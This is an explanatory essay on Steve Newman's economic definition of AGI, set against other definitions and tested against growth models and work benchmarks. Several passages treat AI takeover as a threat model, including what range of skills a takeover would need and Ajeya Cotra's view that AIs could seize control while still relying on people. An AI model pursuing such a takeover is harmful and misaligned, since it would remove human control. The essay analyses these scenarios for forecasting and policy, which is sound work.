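# Steve Newman on what "AGI" should mean and why the definition matters

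## Steve Newman and the dispute behind the word "AGI"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that could do most or all of the intellectual work people do, rather than a single job such as playing chess or filtering spam. The leading AI companies name it as their goal, some governments refer to it in their policies, and forecasters argue over when it will arrive, but they mean very different things by it. Steve Newman, a software founder who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, defines AGI by its economic effect, as AI that could do over 95% of the economy's work in place of people and be worth what it costs. He complains more broadly that people debating AI argue over dates and laws while picturing quite different futures.

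Newman came to the subject from software. With Sam Schillace and Claudia Carpenter he built Writely, which let several people work on one document over the internet. They launched a beta in 2005, Google bought the company in March 2006, and Writely became the basis of Google Docs, as the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly recounts. Newman has been technical founder at eight startups. In his profile at the Roots of Progress Institute, which runs a fellowship for writers, he says he turned to AI the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. He now chairs the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a nonprofit he founded with Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman and Rachel Weinberg. The institute runs The Curve, a yearly conference for people from camps that seldom meet. Newman describes his work in the newsletter as synthesis. He expects other people to write about a new development first, and he looks for the questions underneath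 their disagreements.

The relevant posts span about a year and a half. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* dates from around the end of 2024, since Newman looks ahead to 2025 in it and quotes a then-unpublished paper by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, which describes a slow and a fast path, appeared on January 6, 2025, when the newsletter was still called Am I Stronger Yet?. The name changed that spring with *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI*. Newman published *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* in August 2025. The newsletter directory Reletter lists *The Centaur Era* and *Is AI 2027 Coming True?* among the 2026 issues.

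### What people mean by AGI

Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined and popularized the term "AGI" in 2002, according to Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of its meanings. They wanted to distinguish the old ambition of a broadly capable machine from the "narrow" systems most of the field was building. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a similar account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, saying that some researchers saw projects like Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and felt their colleagues had lost sight of that ambition. A loose term was good enough for that purpose because nothing anyone could build came close to any version of AGI.

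Capability definitions compare a system with a human. Google DeepMind's short version is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". In 2023 a DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris turned the idea into a scale from "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better) through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", with a separate distinction between narrow and general systems. The team put the ChatGPT and Gemini of the time at "Emerging AGI". The scale grades only what a system can do, not how it does it, and Sun adds that it requires neither autonomy nor any effect on the real world. Scientific American found some large gaps in the scale, since the team did not say which tasks to test, how many of them make a system general, or how to set the human standard for comparison. The last gap is a problem because, as Keep the Future Human's *What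 are AGI and superintelligence?* points out, people differ enormously at any given mental task. "Human level" could mean the median adult or the best specialist in each field.

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks a list of accomplishments is the wrong evidence for AGI. He argues that a machine can get through ordinary tasks by memorizing enough examples, so AGI should mean "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data". His ARC-AGI tests therefore use strange visual puzzles that he designs by hand. The puzzles are easy for people and unlike anything the machine saw in training.

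OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had earlier proposed a similar "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI has not stuck to its own wording. Elsewhere it speaks of systems "generally smarter than humans", and its agreement with Microsoft set the threshold at systems able to reach $100 billion in profits, according to The Information's reporting as relayed by Sun. The evaluation group METR classifies profit-based definitions under economic effects rather than capabilities. That seems right, because a very good product might meet the threshold by selling in a large market, while a brilliant machine would miss it if its owner gave it away.

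In his widely read forecast *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects "a drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new hire, messages colleagues on Slack, and can work alone for weeks before returning with a big project finished. Because the worker is remote, it doesn't need to handle physical objects, while OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" might require that, depending on what counts as work. Mitchell recalls that definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, and narrowed to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

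These definitions can disagree about the same system. Suppose a company trains one on decades of records from law firms, hospitals, accountants and software teams. It answers well-specified questions better than a typical professional, in those fields and in most others. But it learns nothing on the job, so every new procedure requires another expensive round of training. Someone also has to divide the work into questions and check the answers. This system is AGI by DeepMind's short definition, although Morris's team does count learning new skills as one of many relevant tasks. Chollet would not call it AGI, because all its skill came from the training data. It doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter because it isn't "autonomous". It also couldn't do the remote worker's job, because it would need the same instructions again each week.

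A machine that learned quickly and worked alone but cost $500 an hour might meet all of these definitions. It would not meet Newman's, because he requires that replacing workers be worth the money, and few jobs pay that much. Conversely, a machine that picked up skills as fast as a bright child but had so far picked up very few would meet Chollet's definition and be useless to an employer. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that such abilities can conflict, since young children learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners.

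Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher writing in 2026, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept. When AI was far from the cloud, people could use the term and understand one another, but today's systems are inside it, past some definitions and well short of others. If AI had improved smoothly from preschooler to PhD level, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Its abilities turned out to be very uneven, so Toner expects that long gaps may separate them. Public claims about when AGI arrives are already far apart, with serious people declaring it achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 while others put it a decade or more away. Newman has also had trouble defining the threshold. In *35 Thoughts* he was sure that the AI of August 2025 was not AGI but admitted that he could not say what it lacked. He tried "memory", "continuous learning", "judgement" and "insight",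 and found each one debatable.

The definition of AGI that a law's drafters have in mind may affect which systems the law covers and who is responsible for what those systems do. Governments have begun to mention AGI in their strategies, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions at once.

### Newman's five questions

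Newman begins *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* with two people who seem to be having a moral argument. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names of what he calls a six-decade campaign of demoralization against technology and life. Daniel Faggella, on the other side, says AGI labs will tout safety just as oil companies tout emission cuts. Newman thinks unstated assumptions about facts often divide such people. Opponents of regulation generally suppose that AI won't be that big a deal, while supporters think it could soon have a massive impact. Each side judges the other's proposals against its own picture of the future, so the proposals make no sense to it.

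Newman's main illustration compares two forecasts from 2023. In an October interview, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that an AI able to build a Dyson sphere would exist by 2030. A Dyson sphere is a swarm of solar panels, or some other structure, that captures all of the sun's energy output. Newman calculates that this is roughly 20 trillion times the energy the world uses today, enough for 40 sextillion people to live at American rates of consumption. Two months earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen had said his best guess was that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half of a percentage point to annual US growth. Over twenty years, that would make the economy about 5 to 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

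Strictly speaking, the two men do not contradict each other. Christiano gave a 15% probability, and it was for what an AI could build, whether or not anyone went on to build it. Cowen gave a central estimate of growth and stressed that it was a guess. But a 15% chance of something that size would dominate anybody's planning, and a reader who had only Cowen's number would have no reason to plan for it. That difference is enough to support Newman's point about policy.

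He then names five questions that he thinks most AI policy arguments come down to:

1. How large will AI's impact be, and when will it come?
2. Could a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war that escalates at machine speed, arrive without warning?
3. Can rival countries cooperate to control the pace of development, or would each have too much to gain by breaking the deal?
4. Would the world be safer if one power controlled the strongest AI (a "unipolar" world), or if many held it and none could overpower the rest?
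5. Should AIs have rights?

The first question has priority because its answer determines how much most of the others matter. Newman breaks it into smaller factual questions: how fast and how broadly AI's abilities will grow, whether they will extend to robots, whether progress will stall near human level, and how much slow adoption, scarce resources and regulation will limit the economic effect. If AI adds only half a point to economic growth, there is little reason for a treaty, and no country will dominate the world by developing it first. If it ends human labor within a few years, everything else on the list becomes urgent. Only the question of rights is somewhat independent of the first, because an AI could conceivably be able to suffer and still add very little to GDP.

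Newman's own examples show that people who agree on the first question can still disagree on policy. Aschenbrenner and the policy proposal *A Narrow Path* both expect AI of overwhelming power. *A Narrow Path* calls for an international oversight system to avert "the threat of extinction". Aschenbrenner thinks any pause would collapse because a three-month lead could decide the race, so he wants the United States and its allies to win it and then negotiate from strength. They disagree on the third question, which is still largely factual.

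In a footnote to the essay, Newman doubts that people who discuss when AGI will arrive all mean the same thing by the word. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had named AGI among the things he was excited about for 2025. Aschenbrenner had written that it was on course for 2027, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected progress toward it to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor mean "a general system that can automate most economically valuable tasks". They call that a high bar because the set of such tasks may keep growing as AI pushes people into new jobs, possibly the ones hardest to automate. Aschenbrenner seems to mean a full replacement for a human worker. Newman could not tell whether Altman's bar was nearly as high.

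Altman's other remarks suggest it was lower, or at least that he did not much care where it stood. In 2024 he said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. By the summer of 2025, AI Magazine (2025) was quoting him as saying that most people from a few years earlier, if shown the current ChatGPT, would call it AGI "for sure", and that the steady rate of progress matters far more than the year anyone declares victory. So his date and the Princeton pair's "decades" could both turn out right. Aschenbrenner's 2027 is harder to reconcile with "decades". A drop-in remote worker would do only the economy's computer-based work, which narrows the gap a little, but a few years and several decades are still far apart.

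Defining terms carefully sometimes makes a disagreement look worse. When Newman announced his institute in 2025, he said he was baffled by two well-qualified sources. The scenario *AI 2027* described superintelligence arriving in as little as three years, while two researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, had just given a podcast interview titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is harder to achieve than AGI, yet the first source expected it decades before the second expected AGI, so no choice of terms will reconcile the two forecasts.

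### Agreeing on the facts and still disagreeing

Newman does not apply this diagnosis to every dispute. He allows that some disputes are rooted in conflicting values, and that sometimes one party is simply wrong. On whether AIs have moral status, he thinks the facts may never supply an answer, even long afterwards. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because values also affect his other questions. For example, someone choosing between a unipolar and a multipolar world has to decide, among other things, whether a permanent tyranny would be worse than a fair chance of a devastating war.

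People who agree on the facts can also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and they probably will when the stakes are very high. Suppose two legislators both believe that an AI project has a 95% chance of ending most disease and a 5% chance of a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. Someone who goes by expected value will approve the project if the catastrophe is less than 19 times as bad as the success is good (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). The forecast doesn't settle that comparison. One legislator counts all the generations who would never be born, judges the catastrophe to be thousands of times as bad as the success is good, and votes no. The other thinks mainly of the people who are ill now and votes yes. A third might reject the calculation altogether, believing that nobody may impose a 5% risk of death on people who never agreed to it.

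The fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, involved both kinds of disagreement. Newman quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compared waiting for harm to refusing nuclear safety rules because no plant had melted down yet. He contrasts Alexander with the policy analyst Dean Ball, whom he reads as assuming that clear evidence of danger will appear before a true catastrophe becomes possible. That is a factual assumption, and Ball does say he has never heard a persuasive argument that waiting for evidence would be too late. But Ball also objected to the precedent, because he expects many promising technologies in the coming decade and does not want lawmakers to get in the habit of regulating them on speculation. Alexander seems to be more afraid of failing to prevent a disaster, while Ball seems more afraid of blocking something useful, a difference that better forecasts would reduce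 but not eliminate.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the same situation from a policymaker's point of view. The experts advising the policymaker disagree wildly, and all of them think the others started from incorrect priors, much as Newman would predict. But every available policy also harms someone. Export controls, for example, deprive certain countries of computers and a very large industry of money. Even if the experts agreed on a timeline, the policymaker would still have to decide who should bear these losses.

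Newman briefly raises a harder problem, which is that many people form their view of sudden catastrophe by intuition, or by motivated reasoning based on whether they want AI regulated. In those cases, people choose facts to fit the values they already hold. More evidence may not change their minds, because they can always find another reason to expect slow or fast progress.

Even so, a factual claim, unlike a dislike, can be proved wrong over time, provided its author has said what would count. In 2026 a reader at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, challenged a forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, with AGI defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The reader replied that if this happened, employment in those fields should be collapsing by the end of 2027, and that anyone who believed the forecast should risk $1,000 to win $3,000 on it, which are fair odds for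 a 25% chance. The definition made a bet possible, but the discussion soon turned to whether plumbing is knowledge work.

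## Newman's definition and the argument for it

In *The Important Thing About AGI is the Impact, Not the Name*, Newman defines AGI as AI that could "cost-effectively replace humans" in over 95% of all economic activity, counting whatever new jobs people move into later. This definition counts plumbing, nursing and roofing, since all three are economic activity. Newman published the post shortly before *Are we on the brink of AGI?* appeared in January 2025.

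### What each part of the definition requires

"Cost-effectively" compares the price of the AI with the wage of the person it would replace. A system that costs $20 an hour to run is cheaper than an American architect but more expensive than a garment worker in Dhaka, so it might qualify as AGI in one country well before another. A fall in the price of computing could also turn an existing system into AGI without making it any more capable.

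"Replace" is the most demanding word in the definition. When a firm hires a bookkeeper, it gives her a login and a few introductions, and she finds out for herself which clients pay late and whom to ask about a missing invoice. Newman expects AGI to adapt to the job in the same way, without the employer having to rebuild the job around it. Rebuilding is slow human work that every workplace has to do for itself. If AI required it, the economy would change only as fast as organizations could reorganize, however capable the AI was.

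Newman also counts whole jobs instead of isolated tasks. If AI could do 80% of the tasks in every job but none of the rest, it would in one sense have automated 80% of work, but every job would still need a person. Even if the automated tasks took no time, each person could do at most five times as much work as before. That would be an enormous boom, but it would end, and employers would still be competing for workers when it did.

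The AI doesn't have to be a single system. If one model did legal work, another drove trucks and thirty more covered the rest of the economy, they would qualify together, although none of them would be general. In practice, the collection would need some generality, because it would have to handle new jobs that nobody had designed it for.

Newman dates AGI from its invention, when AI can first do the work, even if hardly anyone uses it yet. Otherwise the date would depend on how quickly companies sign contracts and legislatures amend licensing rules. *Lab vs. Life*, a later post on his site Second Thoughts, describes a view of progress in which inventions lead to products, people and firms adopt the products, and organizations and laws then change to suit them. In this view, the early steps can advance only with feedback from the later ones. If so, nobody can finish inventing AI that does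 95% of jobs until AI has been used in many of them for years. Invention would then overlap a good deal with deployment, making its date harder to isolate.

OpenAI's definition refers to "most economically valuable work", and "most" could mean 51%. Newman's 95% rules out that reading. Dean Ball has claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition, or was basically AGI. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, rejects the claim and asks for clearer milestones. Newman's threshold is clearer, and the remaining 5% leaves room for work that customers may always want a person to do, such as playing professional football or hearing confession.

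Without the clause about new jobs, the tractor and a few other machines would come close to meeting the definition of AGI when judged against the jobs of 1825. Most people farmed then, and machines now do nearly all of the work those farmers did by hand. The farmers' descendants moved to new jobs in factories, offices and hospitals.

In a hypothetical town with 100 kinds of job, all of equal size, AI becomes able to do 96 of them, which is enough to pass the test if the list of jobs never changes. Over the next decade, the people who lost their work take up 50 new kinds of job, and AI can do only 10 of those. It can now do 106 of the 150 kinds, or 71%, and many people in the town still have jobs. To meet Newman's definition, the AI would have to be able to do at least 47 of the 50 new jobs (143 / 150 = 95.3%), which would leave almost no jobs for displaced workers to move into.

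This clause also makes the threshold hard to observe. Nobody can list the next decade's jobs in the year of the invention, so any verdict will rest partly on a guess. It is also unclear whether the 95% refers to hours, jobs or money. Money is the easiest to count but may be badly misleading, because when machines do something cheaply, its price falls and people spend what they save on other things. Farming takes up a small part of a rich economy largely because machines do so much of it. An economy in which AI did nearly everything might still spend most of its money on the few things that people did. Employment figures have a different weakness, because they reflect which workers employers have replaced, while Newman's definition concerns which workers they could replace.

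### Hypergrowth

Newman sets the threshold this high because he thinks reaching it makes "hypergrowth" possible, his word for an economy whose output per person at least doubles in a single year. At 1.8% a year, income takes about 39 years to double (ln 2 / ln 1.018 = 38.9), which Newman rounds to 40. Ten yearly doublings would multiply income by 2^10, or 1,024, so someone living on $2 a day ($730 a year) would end up with about $747,500 a year. Newman's figure of roughly $730,000 comes from rounding the multiplier to 1,000. At 1.8% a year, the same increase would take almost four centuries. These growth rates are averages, so the person on $2 a day would see that increase only if the poor shared proportionally in the gains.

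Newman thinks hypergrowth needs AI that can do nearly all work, because demand shifts to whatever AI can't do. If films and software become almost free, people will spend more on house repairs and nursing. If those still need human workers, the number of workers will limit how fast the economy can grow.

The town example shows roughly how tight that limit is. Suppose everything the town produces needs all 100 of its original kinds of work in fixed proportions, and AI does 95 of them at no cost. All 100 workers move to the remaining five, which five workers did before. Output rises to 20 times its old level, a little over four doublings, and then stops. Ten doublings would require the share of work that needs people to fall below 0.1%.

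So if growth continues for a decade at Newman's rate, the economy must be able to expand without the 5% of work that his definition leaves to humans. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with AGI and separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. As computing resources expand in the model, the economy automates all of the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. The last 5% could then be work such as live theater, but not power line repair. Growth in computing power also comes to drive economic growth in the model, and output rises in proportion to computing power. Ten doublings of output would therefore require about a thousand times as much computing power, which people or machines would have to build. However, Restrepo assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work, so the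 model does not show that automating 95% is enough to sustain this growth.

### The clustering claim

Hypergrowth is one of several outcomes that Newman thinks need about the same breadth of ability. He calls an outcome "AGI-complete" if it needs AI broad enough to enable hypergrowth as well. The phrase resembles "NP-complete", a computer scientist's term for a family of problems so closely related that a fast method for solving any one of them would yield a fast method for all the others. Set out in steps, his argument, which can be called the clustering claim, goes as follows:

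1. Hypergrowth requires AI that can do nearly all work, because demand shifts to whatever work still needs people.
2. Colonizing space, an AI takeover and the most extreme engineered pandemics each require AI of similar breadth.
3. AI that is broad enough for one of these outcomes is therefore about broad enough for the others.
4. So they all become possible at about the same level of capability, and a useful definition of AGI should mark that level.

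The second premise is the most open to doubt, and it is more convincing for some outcomes than for others. It is most convincing for space, because a colony far from Earth could not send for a technician. Its machines would have to do most of the work of an industrial economy, including mining, refining, manufacturing and repairing almost everything, even things that broke in unforeseen ways. A takeover might need the same range of skills, because an AI that could no longer count on human workers would have to keep the power stations and chip factories running itself. It would need far fewer skills if people kept working under its control. Newman includes only the most extreme pandemics, which would have to overcome everything a whole society could do in response. A lesser pandemic could still be terrible and might not need such broad AI.

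The third step does not strictly follow from the two premises, even if both are true. The premises imply that none of these outcomes can come before AI is very broad, but breadth might not be enough. Colonizing space, for example, might also take decades of new engineering. One could reply that AI able to do nearly all human work could do engineering too, and would speed up whatever was still missing. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgment about technology, whereas the link between NP-complete problems is a mathematical theorem.

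Newman says only that these outcomes become possible together. A government could forbid the most dangerous uses of AI, and a well-behaved AI would never attempt a takeover. Some outcomes might even rule out others, since an early catastrophe could leave no economy to grow. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely can therefore accept the clustering claim. Even if all the outcomes did happen, they could be many years apart, because building factories and settling another planet take different amounts of time.

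### Threshold effects, robots and self-improvement

Newman uses threshold effects to explain how AI's gradual improvement could make several huge consequences possible at once. A threshold effect occurs when gradual improvement makes a technology good enough for some use, and its impact changes suddenly. He takes the idea from Ball, whose Hyperdimensional essay *Thresholds* describes how the iPhone's camera got a little better every year. By around 2012 it was good enough for striking photos on social media without filters, and by around 2017 it was good enough for a highway billboard. One Useful Thing's *Gradually, then Suddenly* gives a more dramatic example. Digital cameras were a niche product until their resolution roughly matched that of a typical Polaroid, and within a couple of years they dominated the market.

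Newman's example is Waymo, the driverless taxi company. A self-driving car that needs a safety driver saves no wages, so years of improvement may have little commercial effect until the car can drive without one. According to *Waymo is growing exponentially* (Lee, 2024), Waymo went from 10,000 paid driverless trips a week to 50,000 in nine months, and then to 100,000 in another three. According to Human Progress, a website that tracks long-run trends, weekly rides rose fivefold in the year to spring 2025 but only about doubled in the following year, to roughly half a million. The usual explanation for the slowdown is that once the technology was good enough, growth was limited by the supply of cars rather than by demand. Humans still drive almost every car trip in the world. Newman avoids the problem of slow deployment by dating AGI from its invention.

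Ball drew a very different conclusion from thresholds. He doubts that AI will resemble the nuclear bomb, "a singular moment that immediately upends the world order", and expects a long series of thresholds that pass without much fanfare. Newman's argument holds only if the thresholds for the largest consequences are close together. The camera and taxi examples show how one use of a technology can take off suddenly, but they aren't evidence that those thresholds are close together.

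Physical work is a further difficulty, because much economic activity involves moving, building or fixing things. Newman expects capable robots to follow within a few years of AI that can do nearly all non-physical work. Under a strict reading of his definition, AGI would not arrive until the robots did, but a delay of a few years makes little difference to the argument. A twenty-year delay would matter a great deal, because demand would shift to physical jobs, consistent with the first premise, and people would do them. Hypergrowth would be delayed, while any dangers that don't require robots might already be present.

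Newman also has to explain why AI would not surpass people in AI research long before it does in other fields. If recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, became powerful early, a laboratory might have AI that far surpassed human researchers while the rest of the economy still depended on people. Newman thinks self-improvement will become a major force only slightly before AGI. In an earlier forum comment, signed snewman, he compared his view with that of Tom Davidson, who had modeled how quickly AI might advance. Davidson expected AI to contribute to AI research somewhat before it contributed to the wider economy. His median estimate was that AI would take 2.9 years to go from being readily able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with an 80% confidence interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Newman thought their opinions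 were mostly compatible but described himself as more conservative about self-improvement and the speed of the transition.

Within Davidson's range, the transition could take less than a year, in which case the largest consequences would become possible at almost the same time, whichever came first. If it took twelve years, an early lead in AI research could matter a great deal, and Newman's claim would depend much more on whether he is right about self-improvement.

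### Why call it AGI?

Newman uses the existing term "artificial general intelligence" even though his definition doesn't fit its literal meaning. The term describes a kind of mind, while his definition does not mention minds and would include a collection of specialized systems. He sets the literal meaning aside because he thinks the name should go to a useful concept, which for him is the level of capability at which AI could change the world most. But his reason for giving the name to this one threshold depends on his claim that the major thresholds cluster together. If hypergrowth became possible ten years after AI could take over, there would be good reason to name each threshold separately.

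## Do the largest consequences of AI arrive together?

Toner would rather drop the term "AGI" than repair it. She finds that people mostly use it either to predict a phase change in the world or to say that AI still has a long way to improve. In the second case, they could speak of AI far more capable than today's. When they predict a phase change, she wants them to name the milestone that will trigger it and explain why. For instance, fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent job losses. AI that supplied its own energy and chips could do without people. If AI were conscious, people ought to treat it differently.

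If these changes come years apart, calling them all "AGI" obscures which to prepare for first. AI might automate a laboratory's research without being able to rewire a house, and nobody knows whether consciousness has anything to do with doing jobs well.

Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, also tries to avoid the term. She denies that AGI is already here. Claude Opus 4.5, which Ball had called basically AGI, could not run a vending machine at a profit, and she thinks AI agents are still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. But she is more interested in a milestone of her own than in that dispute: "a completely self-sufficient AI population". If every human died, such a population could keep copying itself indefinitely, using robots to repair the power stations, mine the quartz and etch the chips. She thinks it might exist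 within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

AI could become self-sufficient before or after it meets Newman's definition of AGI. A population of AIs doesn't need nurses, primary schools or restaurants, so it could be self-sufficient while AI was still able to do far less than the 95% of economic activity that Newman's definition requires. But AI that could do 97% of economic activity would not be self-sufficient if the missing 3% included servicing the machines that print chips. AI would reach both thresholds together only if it became able to do all these things at about the same time, and whether that will happen is the point in dispute.

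Cotra also thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. This would be a bigger problem for Newman than any disagreement over wording, because one of the consequences he considers largest would come well before hypergrowth.

Newman grants that it is reasonable to lump AI's impacts together while AGI is far off, but thinks people must tell them apart as it gets closer. Toner says much the same about the term "AGI", so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how far off AGI is. Suppose a takeover becomes possible five years before hypergrowth does. Someone forecasting from forty years away loses little by giving both the same date, but someone ten years away might prepare for them in the wrong order. If Cotra's forecast is about right, AGI is already close enough that, by Newman's own rule, the impacts should have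 separate names.

Newman could reply that AI has so far reached only the easier definitions. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, meaning that it nearly matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. When he told the model to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment salespeople. The work was impressive, but he stopped the model before it could try to run the business, and guessed that a real attempt would need a few hours of human work a week, so it is still some way from replacing the owner.

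The essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues more radically that no threshold of capability brings a sudden change in AI's impact. Industries need many complementary innovations before general-purpose AI makes them more productive, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. This argument is persuasive for hypergrowth, which would require millions of firms to change how they work. It is much less persuasive for an engineered pandemic, which might need only one group with access to the AI. If adoption is slow, the dangers could therefore arrive years before the prosperity, even if both became possible on the same day. That would not contradict Newman's claim, which is about what is possible, but a government expecting both at once would be badly prepared.

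### How much work does growth need AI to do?

Restrepo's model allows a sharper test of Newman's premise that hypergrowth needs AI able to do nearly all work. In the model, a type of work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either unlimited growth in that work or an unlimited rise in the value of an extra unit of it. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit stay bounded. Restrepo suggests that bottlenecks may include energy, food, shelter, science, logistics and policing, and that supplementary work may include hospitality, design, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics.

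In the model, growth requires AI to do all of the bottleneck work, whatever share of the economy that is. If a quarter of today's work were supplementary, AI that could do the other three quarters would be enough, although it would be 20 percentage points short of Newman's 95% threshold. AI that could do 96% of all work but could not maintain the power grid would meet the threshold and still leave a bottleneck. So 95% could be too high or too low. Restrepo gives no better number, and says that the boundary between bottleneck and supplementary work will depend on people's future preferences and on how the economy organizes production.

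How much one unautomated bottleneck matters depends on how easily other work can make up for it. In the town described earlier, which needed all its kinds of work in fixed proportions, output stopped growing at 20 times its old level. Economists often use a more forgiving formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which more of one kind of work partly compensates for less of another. With 95% of the work automated, it gives

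Y = A × Q^0.95 × L^0.05

where Y is output, Q is computing power, L is human labor and A is a constant. The human work still counts as a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, because an extra hour of it becomes ever more valuable as Q grows, but it no longer stops growth. With L fixed, ten doublings of output require about 1,475 times as much computing power (2^(10/0.95)), compared with 1,024 times if AI did everything. With 90% automated the figure is about 2,200, and with 80% it is about 5,800.

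In this version, hypergrowth gets steadily easier as AI takes on more work, and it does not start at 95% or any other particular level of ability. Newman's premise fits best in an economy closer to the town, where people cannot easily substitute one kind of work for another. Real economies are probably somewhere in between. Restrepo's main results hold for a wide range of cases, so they do not show how much the last few percent would hold back growth.

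His definition of "AGI" could also be met earlier than Newman's. In the model, AGI exists once enough computing power could reproduce any kind of human work, even at an absurd price, whereas Newman requires the AI to be worth paying for. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each kind of work only when they can afford to, total wages rise smoothly, and the invention of AGI need not cause any sudden change. If computing power is plentiful and better algorithms are what's missing, firms automate each kind of work as soon as someone works out how. Wages can then jump or fall suddenly, for different workers at different times.

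Restrepo then lets AI do scientific work as well. Output in the long run grows at the rate

g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

where g_Q is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, output can double every year while computing power grows by only about 41% a year. That would be hypergrowth. However, Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, and he stresses that an explosion of growth would require an explosion of computing power too. The model allows for Newman's boom without giving a reason to expect it.

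### Paid work and cyberattacks

No measurement yet covers 95% of the economy. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest tests of paid work. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and the necessary files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent's score is the percentage of projects on which a majority of the evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

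In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Many failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on a July update, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 16.1%. That was almost twice the score of the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 still failed more than four-fifths of the projects.

Better models probably do not account for all of this rise. In the July tests, a second AI agent played a demanding client, inspecting the work and sending it back for repairs, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. An employer wouldn't care whether the improvement came from the model or the set-up around it. But the budget matters for Newman's definition, because an agent that spent the full $150 would cost more than a person on any project that a person would do for $100. The headline score does not include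 cost, although the index has a separate measure that counts only the savings from cheaper AI work.

Even a score of 95% would not establish AGI in Newman's sense. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work in teams, such as project management. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The brief and files come from the professional who did the original job, so the AI doesn't have to find out what the client wants or gather the materials, as Newman's replacement bookkeeper would. The index samples only existing work, while Newman also counts jobs that don't exist yet. Mazeika and colleagues give him some support on this last point, since they think AI that could automate all current remote work, and not merely fit the test, would probably be general enough to take up new jobs as they appeared.

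The models did less well in tests inside a single workplace. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI the regular work of their own research group, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research. The best models met 65% of the items on which the group would judge an employee, and the work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected outright. The group had already dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the group's standard for employees.

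The charts are an example of a small threshold effect, and they suggest that AI takes over tasks one at a time, as it becomes good enough at each. Fable 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), yet it was one of the six models that fell short in Epoch's testing. This uneven progress fits Ball's description of a long series of quiet thresholds. It does not refute Newman, because he expects the largest consequences to come only once AI can do the tasks that are hardest for it. But it makes it less likely that all the consequences will arrive together at one level of general ability. None of these tests shows how long AI will take to become as good at physical work as it is at work on a computer.

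AI might be useful for crime before it can do the hardest tasks, because an attacker needs only the skills that a particular attack requires. Newman's claim covers only devastating cyberattacks, so a rise in ordinary ones would not directly contradict it. But such a rise could do serious harm long before AI could run an economy, and a law that took effect only at AGI would come too late to address it. The claim would be hard to defend if attackers used AI well short of AGI to shut down a country's banks or power supply for weeks. Replying that such an attack was not devastating enough would make the claim true by definition, because "devastating" would then mean "needs AGI". It is also unclear when a large number of ordinary attacks would together count as a devastating one.

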